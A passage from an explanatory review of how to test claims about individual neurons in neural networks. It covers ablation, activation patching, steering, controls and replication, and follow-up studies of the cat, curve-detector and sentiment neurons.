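S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the divisor falls so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. If S/S′ is 1.05, the logit rises by about 0.23, and the head appears to have been lowering it. For a head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the remaining values were scaled up on 91% of tokens after resampling, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation, which is another reason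 to be careful with zero ablation.

Both studies ablated components much larger than a single neuron, so it is less clear how strongly a model responds to the loss of one neuron. They still show that an ablation with no effect doesn't prove the unit does nothing. It is safer to report the direct effect alongside the total effect, and to repeat the ablation with the likely backups also removed.

The direct effect has its own weakness, because layers also partly cancel each other's contributions even when nobody has intervened. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers' contributions to the residual stream had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 in five of seven families of open models, most consistently in the first two-thirds of the network. If two contributions are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means that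 the second cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern appeared gradually during training, but was absent from GPT-2, the model in which researchers did much of the early work on single neurons. When Patrawala and colleagues changed how strongly one layer contributed, the next layer's correction changed to match.

### Patching between matched inputs

Activation patching avoids some of these problems because the replacement value comes from a carefully chosen second input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of finding the part of a model that recalls a landmark's location. A researcher copies a unit's value from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the unit affects which city the model names.

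A convenient measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

share transferred = (patched score − Colosseum score) / (Eiffel Tower score − Colosseum score)

If the score is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum and 0 after the patch, the unit transfers half of the difference.

The two inputs should differ in only one respect. Activations that reflect what the inputs share are then nearly the same in both runs, so patching them has little effect. For example, a coordinate with a massive activation would look very important under zero ablation, but patching it between two such prompts should have almost no effect. Matching the inputs also makes the claim more specific. The landmark pair tests whether a unit helps determine which city the model names, but it can't reveal a unit that helps the model recognise that the answer should be a city.

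Patching can still miss redundant units. If the three units from the earlier example each add 2 on one prompt and nothing on the other, patching any one of them raises the total only from 0 to 2, below the threshold of 3.

Patching sets a unit to a value that it takes on some input, but there may be no input that produces that value together with the other activations in the run.

### The dormant pathway

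Researchers also patch directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B moves B's activation along v until it matches A's in that direction:

patched activation = activation on B + (A's activation · v − B's activation · v) × v

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can work perfectly even though the model never uses the direction. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged:

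hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × second unit + third unit

The first unit copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is zero for every input. The third produces the entire output. Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

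The patch therefore has exactly the effect expected of a direction that carries the input, although it doesn't touch the only unit through which the input normally reaches the output. The first unit's activation differs between the two inputs, and the second unit provides a dormant pathway to the output, which the network never uses by itself.

They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the right name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 plays little part. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that MLP, and another in the residual stream after it, to transfer the name's position between matched sentences. They then measured how much each patch reduced the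 model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patch | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches give similar results. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the patch leaves out the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output. Patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. Such unused parts are easy to find because the MLP's output matrix compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers,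 which is hard to explain if the patch reveals something the MLP has learned.

A related problem can affect single neurons. Suppose one neuron in a layer adds 2 to a logit whenever a name comes first, and another subtracts 2 in the same cases. The layer has no net effect on the logit, but patching either neuron alone changes it by 2. Each neuron affects the output in a sense, but it would be misleading to say that the model uses the first one to track the name. Patching the whole layer shows that the two effects cancel, because the logit stays the same.

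#### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Some of them had developed the method that finds these directions, and they regard the results as facts about how networks represent information. They make three main objections.

One problem is that the test for an illusion also rejects directions that clearly carry the signal. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the direction (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from input 5 into input 1 along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect survives, so the test classifies the one unit that carries the signal as an illusion.

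This objection depends on the length of the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is only 0.45. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, the patch changes the hidden units to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to exactly 5, so nothing is lost, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss even larger. However, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also passes the rescaled test, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the good direction. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling, because the output uses only one dimension. The evidence from GPT-2 is much better, since the comparison with the whole MLP supports the same conclusion.

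Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the effect by the reduction in the model's preference. The MLP patch reduced that preference by 46.7%, but it changed the answer to the other name in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find anything, and note that a shift in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues argue that a single component rarely determines the answer, but that three with this effect would do so together. Both points are reasonable, and they are a good reason to report both logits and answers.

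The last objection concerns a separate experiment on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of prompts. A direction trained this way may only produce one particular answer. This is a fair criticism of that experiment, but not of the one on names, where they tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about words, since both groups expect such directions to be common. The warning from Makelov and colleagues seems right for someone who wants to know what a unit does in normal use. Every input to the small network leaves the second unit at zero, so the state (3, 2, 1) never occurs without a patch. Researchers can reduce the risk by also patching the whole layer, testing on new pairs, and checking that the patched activations resemble those from real inputs. Makelov and colleagues also recommend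 searching in the residual stream, which earlier information at the same token cannot bypass.

### What successful steering shows

If raising a unit's activation makes a model produce insults, the unit is sufficient to cause insults under those conditions. This doesn't show that the unit is active when the model is rude without this intervention. An effect at one steering strength also doesn't establish what the unit represents.

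Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. Someone who tested only one of these strengths would have good evidence for labelling the vector with that task, but would miss the other three. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third one.

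A few ReLU neurons are enough to show how this can happen. Let a be the strength along some direction, and suppose later neurons compute

ReLU(a − 1) − 2 × ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)

The result is 0 when a is at most 1, rises to 1 when a is 2, and is 0 again from 3 upwards. If this sum controlled one behaviour and a similar sum with different thresholds controlled another, the same direction would cause the first behaviour at a strength of 2 and the second at, for example, 6.

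Hewitt's experiment shows that such directions exist, but not that they are common. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, and one could object that a unit found in a model would behave more predictably. Hewitt replies that vectors made by averaging activations, or taken from sparse autoencoders, are no more natural, and asks anyone who disagrees to define "natural". That doesn't fully answer the objection, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear. But whoever proposes a meaning for a unit should show that it holds at more than one strength, and the test takes little compute.

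Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* also finds that a vector can steer a model's behaviour without representing the intended concept. Shukla made steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, using four methods and five layers, and decomposed them into the features of a sparse autoencoder. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, though this may be partly because the autoencoder has no good feature for some of the concepts.

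A failed steering experiment is also hard to interpret. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the differences between examples with and without a behaviour point in similar directions. Steering may therefore fail on a behaviour that the model represents, if that behaviour has no single coherent direction. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, describes vectors that work on one prompt and fail on the next. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often needs extreme strengths partly because the next layer may remove some of what a researcher adds. Like zero ablation, extreme strengths put the model in a state that it never reaches in normal use.

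### Controls

Comparing the unit with something else remedies most of these errors. Suppose ablating unit A lowers a model's accuracy at recognising toxic comments from 90% to 60%.

Repeating the ablation on random units shows how much damage an arbitrary unit does. If A does more damage than each of 99 random units, and nobody used the same test questions to choose A, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 100. But most random units are small and inactive, so they are an easy comparison. A better comparison uses units from the same layer that are active on a similar share of tokens and make contributions of similar size to the residual stream.

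A matched comparison isn't enough to show that a unit has a special role in one behaviour. The super weight passes it easily, because removing thousands of comparable weights does little harm, and Qin and colleagues also found only modest damage when they removed up to 1,000 of the units with the largest activations. But removing the super weight harms other behaviours too, which rules out a special role in any one of them. Researchers should therefore test arithmetic, translation and ordinary text prediction alongside toxicity. Steering needs the same kind of testing. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* warns that steering often makes models worse in general, and recommends checking for this with small versions of standard benchmarks and perplexity on good text. The tests should measure abilities separately, because a single overall score can hide serious damage to one of them, as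 it did in the ablations by Morcos and colleagues.

A dose-response curve shows how the behaviour changes as the unit's value changes. One might set the unit to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times its normal value and record the logits each time. If the unit promotes toxicity, the curve should rise steadily over the range that occurs in real text, and lowering the unit should have the opposite effect to raising it. Hewitt's vector would fail this test because it produces different behaviours at different strengths. An effect that appears only at ten times the largest normal value shows that the unit can be used to force the behaviour, but it is weak evidence about what the unit normally does. A flat curve is ambiguous, since backup components can hide the effect over part of the range.

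The strongest of these controls is a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists use to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. It requires a second unit, B, with the reverse effect:

| Ablation | Recognising toxicity | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Unit A | 60% | 89% |
| Unit B | 88% | 65% |
| Matched random units (average) | 89% | 89% |

The result for unit B makes it much less likely that disturbing unit A harms toxicity recognition only because that ability is more fragile than arithmetic. If it were more fragile, any serious disturbance would harm it first, but disturbing unit B ruins the model's arithmetic and leaves toxicity recognition almost untouched.

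A search can produce this pattern by chance. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points. If someone ablates 1,000 units that have no real effect, and measured accuracy varies by about that much, the worst result on the toxicity test will be around 10 points below normal. Ablating a different unit will probably lower arithmetic accuracy by about as much. Together, the two results would look like a double dissociation, so the final measurements need questions that weren't used to choose A and B.

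A double dissociation shows that the two abilities depend on different units. It doesn't show that A is the only unit of its kind, or that A represents toxicity, since A might track swear words or the word "you". Few claims about single neurons pass this test. The French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues ablated in the smallest Pythia model meets half of it, since removing the neuron harmed French and hardly anything else. A second neuron whose removal harmed German but not French would complete the test.

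## Deciding what may be claimed

Researchers often make stronger claims in a paper's abstract than their tests support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 185 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They sorted both into three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what the model would have done on a particular input if something inside it had been different. "Correlates with" belongs to the lowest level, "mediates" to the middle one, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" to the highest. They found that 53.5% of the claims were worded more strongly than the method justified. Most of these were one level too strong, typically because they described a patching result as "the" circuit for a behaviour.

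The percentage depends heavily on how one reads the verbs. A language model did the main annotation, and when seven models repeated it with identical instructions, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The word "encodes" helps explain the disagreement. The annotators' instructions put it at the highest level, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. Authors would do better to avoid the word and state what they measured.

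### Claims in rising order of strength

The table uses X for a concept, such as toxicity, and Y for a behaviour, such as recognising toxic comments.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The unit correlates with X | Its value differs between inputs with and without X, on data that played no part in finding it | No difference on new data |
| It responds selectively to X | Most of its firings on ordinary text are on X, and it fires on varied examples of X but not on near misses | Most firings are on something else, or near misses activate it as often |
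| It contributes to behaviour Y | Ablating or patching it on ordinary inputs changes Y by more than the same change to matched units | Matched units have the same effect, or it has none even without its likely backups |
| It is a detector of X | It responds selectively to X, and patching it between inputs that differ only in X changes what the model does about X | It responds to something that usually accompanies X, or the rest of the model ignores it |
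| It is the only unit that Y depends on | Ablating it removes Y and little else, and Y survives the ablation of any other units | Y survives without it, or disappears when other units are ablated |

A unit can contribute to a behaviour without responding selectively to anything. The coordinates with massive activations are an example, since nearly everything the model does depends on them.

The claim in the last row is almost always false if taken literally. A neuron computes its activation from the outputs of earlier layers, so a behaviour that depends on the neuron also depends on those layers. "The only unit in its layer" is a more reasonable claim, but to support it researchers would have to test all the other units in the layer, alone and in groups.

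Barez and colleagues propose scores for some of this evidence:

necessity = 1 − (score with the unit ablated / normal score)

sufficiency = score with everything else ablated / normal score

specificity = size of the effect on Y / total size of the effects on Y and on the control behaviours

These scores need careful reading. If ablation lowers accuracy on a two-choice test from 90% to 50%, the model is only guessing, yet the necessity score is just 0.44. Subtracting the 50% chance rate from both accuracies before computing the score gives the expected 1. Specificity depends on how many control behaviours the researchers include. If an ablation lowers Y by 30 points and each control by 1, specificity is 0.97 with one control and 0.5 with thirty. A single neuron will nearly always have a low sufficiency score, because ablating everything else also removes the neuron's normal input.

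### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

One of the most thoroughly tested claims about neurons concerns ten units in layer 3b of the image classifier InceptionV1, which respond to curved lines, each at its own preferred orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, divided the claim that these neurons detect curves into four parts: curves cause the response, rather than something correlated with them; many kinds of curve do so; the neurons have no meaningful second function; and together they cover all orientations. Much of the detailed evidence comes from one of the ten, 3b:379.

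They began by generating images that made the neurons fire as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the procedure rewarded variety. Everything in such an image is there because it raises the activation, so the neurons can't be responding only to something that tends to accompany curves in photographs. But this method is poor at finding a neuron's secondary meanings, and it later turned out to have misled researchers about InceptionV1's supposed dog neurons.

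Photographs from across the activation range help fill that gap. Neuron 3b:379 fires in 11% of cases. Its strongest activations come from curves at its preferred orientation, and weaker ones come from curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. Straight lines leave it close to its threshold, and curves at very different orientations push it furthest below. This makes it unlikely that the neuron commonly responds to something else at lower activations. Many of the strongest examples were clocks, so Cammarata and colleagues also traced which neurons in the previous layer had driven the activation. They found that the curves in the images had caused it, which rules out a clock detector.

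Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images without seeing the activations, to prevent expectations from influencing the labels. The labels matched the activations well when the neuron fired strongly, but strong firings are very rare, and Cammarata noticed no curve in many images with weaker activations. The article gives no precision or recall, on the grounds that labelling errors would dominate the recall. Instead, it weights each activation by its size, so one activation of 500 counts as much as five of 100. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output.

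Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45% to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images. This is the weakest part of their case. Tracing the activations revealed faint curves in many of the images labelled as unrelated, but the previous layer consists partly of line and curve detectors, so its activity isn't independent evidence that an image contains a curve. Having a second person label the same images would have been a better check.

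Drawn images let the researchers change one property at a time. Simple curves with the right orientation and curvature raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, so the neuron doesn't depend on a particular texture or object. The researchers then used angles to test whether any shape with the right orientation would activate it. The neuron responded somewhat when one arm of an angle lined up with its preferred curve, more when both did, and more still as the corner became rounder. It therefore prefers curves to corners. But barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron isn't a robust detector.

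The researchers tested whether the ten neurons belong together by rotating photographs that activated one of them and plotting the responses of all ten. As one neuron's activation fell, its neighbour's rose, which wouldn't happen if the neurons were unrelated and just happened to have similar top examples. The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the orientations they cover, which neurons that respond to curves at two orientations partly fill.

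The network's weights provide a different kind of evidence. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe how a simpler curve detector in the previous layer connects to one in 3b with the same orientation. The connection is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the image, and the large positive weights are arranged along a curve. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for small pieces of curve that lie along a larger one. They saw no sign in the weights that anything else makes the neuron fire, but they didn't understand many of the small weights and accept that a rare second cause could exist. In the next layer, neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes use the curve detectors as one would expect. This shows that the network doesn't compute the curves and then ignore them, but it doesn't measure how much the final classification depends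 on them.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) then used the algorithm read from the weights to build a network by hand. Its artificial curve neurons responded much like the natural ones to drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the explanation is detailed enough to build working curve detectors, which a merely plausible explanation might not be. The comparison used drawn curves, so it doesn't establish how closely the two sets of neurons would agree on photographs.

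This is good evidence for calling the neurons detectors, but the claim is about a family of neurons. Neuron 3b:379 detects curves only near one orientation, and InceptionV1 also has curve neurons in three neighbouring layers. The family may also be incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found that some seemingly uninterpretable neurons also help represent interpretable features.

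Curves are unusually easy to study because researchers can draw them with any radius and orientation, yet Cammarata and colleagues spent months on work they had expected to take a week. Toxicity is harder to study because nobody can vary the toxicity of a sentence while keeping everything else the same.

### An invented candidate, from ranking to verdict

Most candidates pass some tests and fail others. Suppose a researcher searches a language model's 400,000 neurons for a toxicity detector and picks out neuron 4,071 in layer 18. The neuron, the model and all the results below are invented.

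| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Search on 2,000 labelled comments | Correlation with toxicity of 0.41, the highest of all 400,000 neurons |
| Another 2,000 comments | Correlation of 0.36 |
| Top 20 examples | 19 contain insults |
| 1 million tokens of random text | Fires on 600 of the 1,000 toxic tokens and on 5,400 others |
| Mean ablation, 4,000 new comments | Accuracy at recognising toxicity falls from 90.0% to 88.8% |
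| Mean ablation of ten matched neurons, one at a time | Accuracy falls by 0.7 to 1.7 points, 1.2 on average |
| Steering at three times the highest normal activation | Replies with insults rise from 2% to 30%, and correct arithmetic answers fall from 90% to 65% |

The neuron clearly correlates with toxicity. The best of 400,000 unrelated neurons would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.11 by chance on 2,000 comments, and this neuron's correlation held up on new comments.

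The neuron doesn't respond selectively to toxicity, despite its excellent top examples. It fires on 60% of toxic tokens and 0.54% of others, so it is about 110 times as likely to fire on a toxic token. But toxic tokens are so rare that they account for only 10% of its firings. Suppose the other 90% are mostly in angry sports commentary and text in capitals. The researcher might rename it a neuron for heated language. That may be right, but the researcher got the new label from these million tokens, so they can't also be used to test it.

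Suppose the ablation turned 74 correct answers into wrong ones and 26 wrong answers into correct ones. The net loss is 48 answers out of 4,000, or 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.25 points, so the ablation has a real effect. But removing a comparable neuron does just as much harm on average, so the result is no evidence that this neuron has a special role. Backup components could be compensating for the loss and masking a larger effect, but the researcher can't claim that without finding them.

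Steering the neuron to an activation far above any that occurs in normal use can make the model more insulting. It also ruins the model's arithmetic, so the insults may be partly a symptom of wider disruption. Joshi and colleagues describe successful steering as finding a "control handle", which is a weaker claim than that the model represents the concept there, and in this case even the handle isn't specific to insults.

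The strongest sentence that these results allow is something like this:

> In this model, the activation of neuron 4,071 correlates with toxic language, and forcing it far above its normal range produces more insults and more arithmetic errors.

The researcher should report the low precision and the results for the matched neurons immediately afterwards. They can't call the neuron a toxicity detector, because it fails the selectivity requirement. It isn't a master neuron either, because the model still recognises toxicity with 88.8% accuracy without it.

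### Replication

The sentence begins "In this model" because a model trained from a different random initialization probably has nothing similar at layer 18, neuron 4,071. To repeat the test in that model, a researcher first has to look for a neuron that is active on the same tokens.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and calculated, for each neuron in one version,

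excess correlation = average over the other versions of (highest correlation with any neuron − highest correlation with any randomly rotated axis)

The rotated axes correct for chance matches. A neuron with a best match of 0.8 and a best rotated match of 0.2 has an excess of 0.6. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, or about 1.3%, had an excess above 0.5. In GPT-2 Small, about 4% did. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled threshold. Both models are small and old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

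Neurons with counterparts in other versions of the model usually had clear interpretations, so finding a counterpart is a good sign. Without one, the claim can't be extended to "models of this kind", but it may still hold for the original model, because another version may spread the same concept over several neurons.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, are easier to compare because a neuron keeps its place throughout a run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied a similar measure to five versions of GPT-2 Small at three checkpoints. The share of neurons with counterparts rose from 4.74% to 5.71% between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps. More than 80% of the neurons with counterparts at one checkpoint still had them at a later one. In the last two layers the figure was more than 90%, so claims about middle layers need this check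 most.

Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, whereas zeroing all the others changed them very little. Read literally, this means the model hardly needed about 95% of its neurons. That is hard to believe, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

With a small model, researchers can vary both the random seed and the training checkpoint. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of attention heads that help to resolve ambiguous words, repeated its analysis on nine seeds of a 14-million-parameter model at 154 checkpoints each, or 1,386 versions in all. This would be too expensive for a frontier model, but testing even two or three seeds of a smaller one would show whether a finding is an accident of one training run.

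Fine-tuned versions matter most to anyone who wants to use a neuron as a monitor, because companies fine-tune models before releasing them and often again afterwards. The neuron stays at the same position in the network, but fine-tuning can change what activates it without changing how later layers use it, or the reverse. Anyone monitoring the neuron therefore has to repeat both the tests on ordinary text and the ablation after fine-tuning, and may have to choose a new threshold.

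Rewording the prompts is a much cheaper test. Barez and colleagues measure how consistent an ablation's effect is across paraphrases:

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect / average squared effect)

If ablating a neuron lowers a logit by 1 on each of four paraphrases, the consistency is 1. If it lowers the logit by 4 on one paraphrase and 0 on the other three, the average effect is the same but the consistency is only 0.25. In that case, the neuron may be responding to a particular word.

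### What to report

Researchers should report how many units they searched, because a correlation of 0.41 is much weaker evidence after 400,000 tests than after one. They should also count the concepts, layers and ranking methods they tried and abandoned.

Researchers should also report which data they used to choose the unit, describe it and run the final tests, and whether those data overlap. For an ablation, they should give the replacement value, the tokens and layers where they applied it, and how they chose the matched units. They should report an average effect with the share of inputs on which the effect was large enough to matter, since a few prompts may account for the whole average.

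Negative results are the easiest to leave out. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often show carefully selected examples without the failures. If a researcher tested 20 candidates in full and only one passed, the report should mention the other 19 so that other researchers know which units not to spend time on.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to go further and list the assumptions that connect an experiment to its conclusion. For a patching result, one assumption is that the patch didn't work through a dormant pathway. Authors would explain why they believe each assumption, what would count against it and how the conclusion would change if it were false. None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined had such a section. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but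 they used only abstracts and basic details for that set, so they couldn't tell what sections those papers contained.

They acknowledge that such sections could turn into boilerplate. Researchers would find it harder to write empty phrases if they had to state in advance which result would make them drop the claim. For neuron 4,071, the researcher could have written before the final tests that it would not count as a toxicity detector if fewer than half of its firings were on toxic tokens, or if ablating it did no more harm than ablating matched neurons.

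## Well-known neuron claims and what follow-up found

Neuron 4,071 is a made-up example, but several real neurons became famous on similar evidence. Researchers who re-examined them have mostly found that each neuron does something close to what its discoverers described, and that many other neurons do it too.

### The cat neuron and random directions

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained an autoencoder with a billion connections on frames from 10 million YouTube videos. It learned to rebuild its input while keeping its activity sparse. They reported that, even without labels, the network developed neurons that detect human faces, human bodies and cat faces.

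To find the cat neuron, they showed the network 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. They tried 20 thresholds on every neuron and kept the best result, then did the same for the other two concepts:

| Accuracy | Human faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
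| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

Choosing the neuron and threshold on the test pictures inflates these figures, but not by much, since the search through the untrained network had the same advantage and reached only 66.0% for cats. When Le and colleagues retrained the network without the frames in which a face detector found a face, the accuracy of the best face neuron fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, so the original network had learned something about faces by seeing them.

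An accuracy of 74.8% is still poor for a detector. If the neuron were equally accurate on cats and on other pictures, and one picture in 100 showed a cat, only about 3% of the pictures it flagged would contain one. Le and colleagues also never switched the neuron off to see what changed. They used the trained network as the starting point for an image classifier, but that drew on the whole network. They established that the neuron correlates with cat faces and that this correlation came from training.

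In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues questioned whether single neurons were worth looking at. They collected the pictures that most strongly activated individual units in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an early image classifier, then did the same for random weighted sums of the units. Both sets of pictures had clear themes, such as digits with a round stroke at the bottom. The researchers concluded that the meaning was in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

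This was a good reason to distrust lists of top examples, and the later work on BERT's sentence vectors supported the same conclusion. But Szegedy and colleagues judged the lists by eye and looked only at the strongest activations. They also didn't make the comparison in the network with the cat neuron, so they didn't show that this neuron was no better than a random direction.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced judgement by eye with a measurement. They assembled pictures in which people had marked the areas showing each of 1,197 visual concepts, such as lamps, legs and colours. For each unit, they marked where its activation was in the top 0.5% and calculated the overlap (intersection over union, or IoU) with each concept's area. A unit counted as a detector if the overlap exceeded 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

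Randomly rotating the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer cut the number of concepts detected by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information and the next layer could have undone the rotation. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a later version of the work, reports that rotation also greatly reduced interpretability in two AlexNets trained on different sets of pictures.

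The two findings are compatible. Finding a theme among the top few pictures is easy for almost any direction, as it was with BERT's sentences. Matching a labelled concept across a whole collection is much harder, because both misses and false alarms lower the score. Some random directions do match a concept, since a fifth of the count remained after the rotation.

However, an overlap of 0.04 is a low threshold for calling a unit a "detector". If a unit's active area is as large as the concept's, about 8% of each needs to coincide. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not how the networks compared, so the rotation result doesn't depend on that choice. When they asked people to check the labels in the last layer, 71% seemed to fit, compared with 91% of labels written by other people.

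The idea that an image classifier's units are special has therefore held up, and the ablations by Zhou and colleagues described earlier also support it. The cat neuron has been shown to respond more to cat faces than to other pictures. Reporting its precision on images with a realistic share of cats would have shown how far it was from being a cat detector, and rotating the axes of its network would have tested whether it was special.

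### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was an LSTM, a type of network that preceded transformers. It read text one character at a time, updating a memory of 4,096 numbers. After it had read a film review, one of these numbers usually indicated whether the review was positive.

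A threshold on this unit correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred that this unit held nearly everything the model retained about sentiment. They also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews, which made the reviews mostly positive or mostly negative. Some of the negative ones still included praise, such as "Great little item."

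Adding the other 4,095 units to the sentiment neuron raises accuracy by only 0.58 points, so they contain little information about sentiment that the neuron lacks. They may still duplicate what it contains, so the two accuracies don't show that the neuron alone holds this information. Testing that requires removing the neuron and training the classifier on the remaining units.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this on four sets of reviews:

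| Units available to the classifier | SST (film reviews) | MR (film reviews) | CR (product reviews) | IMDB (long film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |

On every set, the classifier without the sentiment neuron did better than the one that used only that neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. Comparing 100 units with one is uneven, but the result shows how widely the information is spread. When they removed units in order of their weight in the full classifier, highest first, the classifier was still as good as the sentiment neuron with only about 100 units left.

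The suggestion that the neuron can hinder classification goes too far. It rests on a gain of 0.11 points on SST from removing the neuron, which is less than the standard error for an accuracy of 92%, 0.27 points even with 10,000 test sentences.

The ablation removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's input but not from the language model, so the neuron could still influence other units while the model processed each review. The experiment therefore shows that other units carry the same information by the end of the review, but they might get it from the sentiment neuron. Testing this would require holding the neuron at its average value while the model processes the review, then checking both the other units and the model's predictions.

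They also tested the classifier that uses all the units in the model's memory. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST review, its accuracy dropped from 91.76% to 52.17%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word made little difference, but ten brought accuracy down to about 50%. The classifier seemed to judge the whole review but depended heavily on the last few words. A test set of ordinary reviews wouldn't reveal this, because their endings usually agree with the rest.

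Much of the original claim is still supported. The neuron tracks sentiment, and setting its value changes the sentiment of what the model writes. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model from scratch, a strongly predictive neuron appeared again, with its sign reversed, and Nvidia had found the same in its own reproduction. Few famous neurons have this kind of support. Only the suggestion that sentiment was stored nowhere else turned out to be wrong. Deleting the neuron and retraining the classifier would have shown this in 2017.

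Transformers seem to have a similar sentiment feature, but not on a single neuron. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that sentiment lies mostly along one direction in the model's activations, and that intervening on this direction affects behaviour. In GPT-2 Small, several neurons write to this direction. One seems to respond to phrases such as "not hesitate", and another to "however" when it follows something negative. The model could therefore represent sentiment with a single number, as the LSTM appeared to, even if no single coordinate of the residual stream held that number.

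### Knowledge neurons

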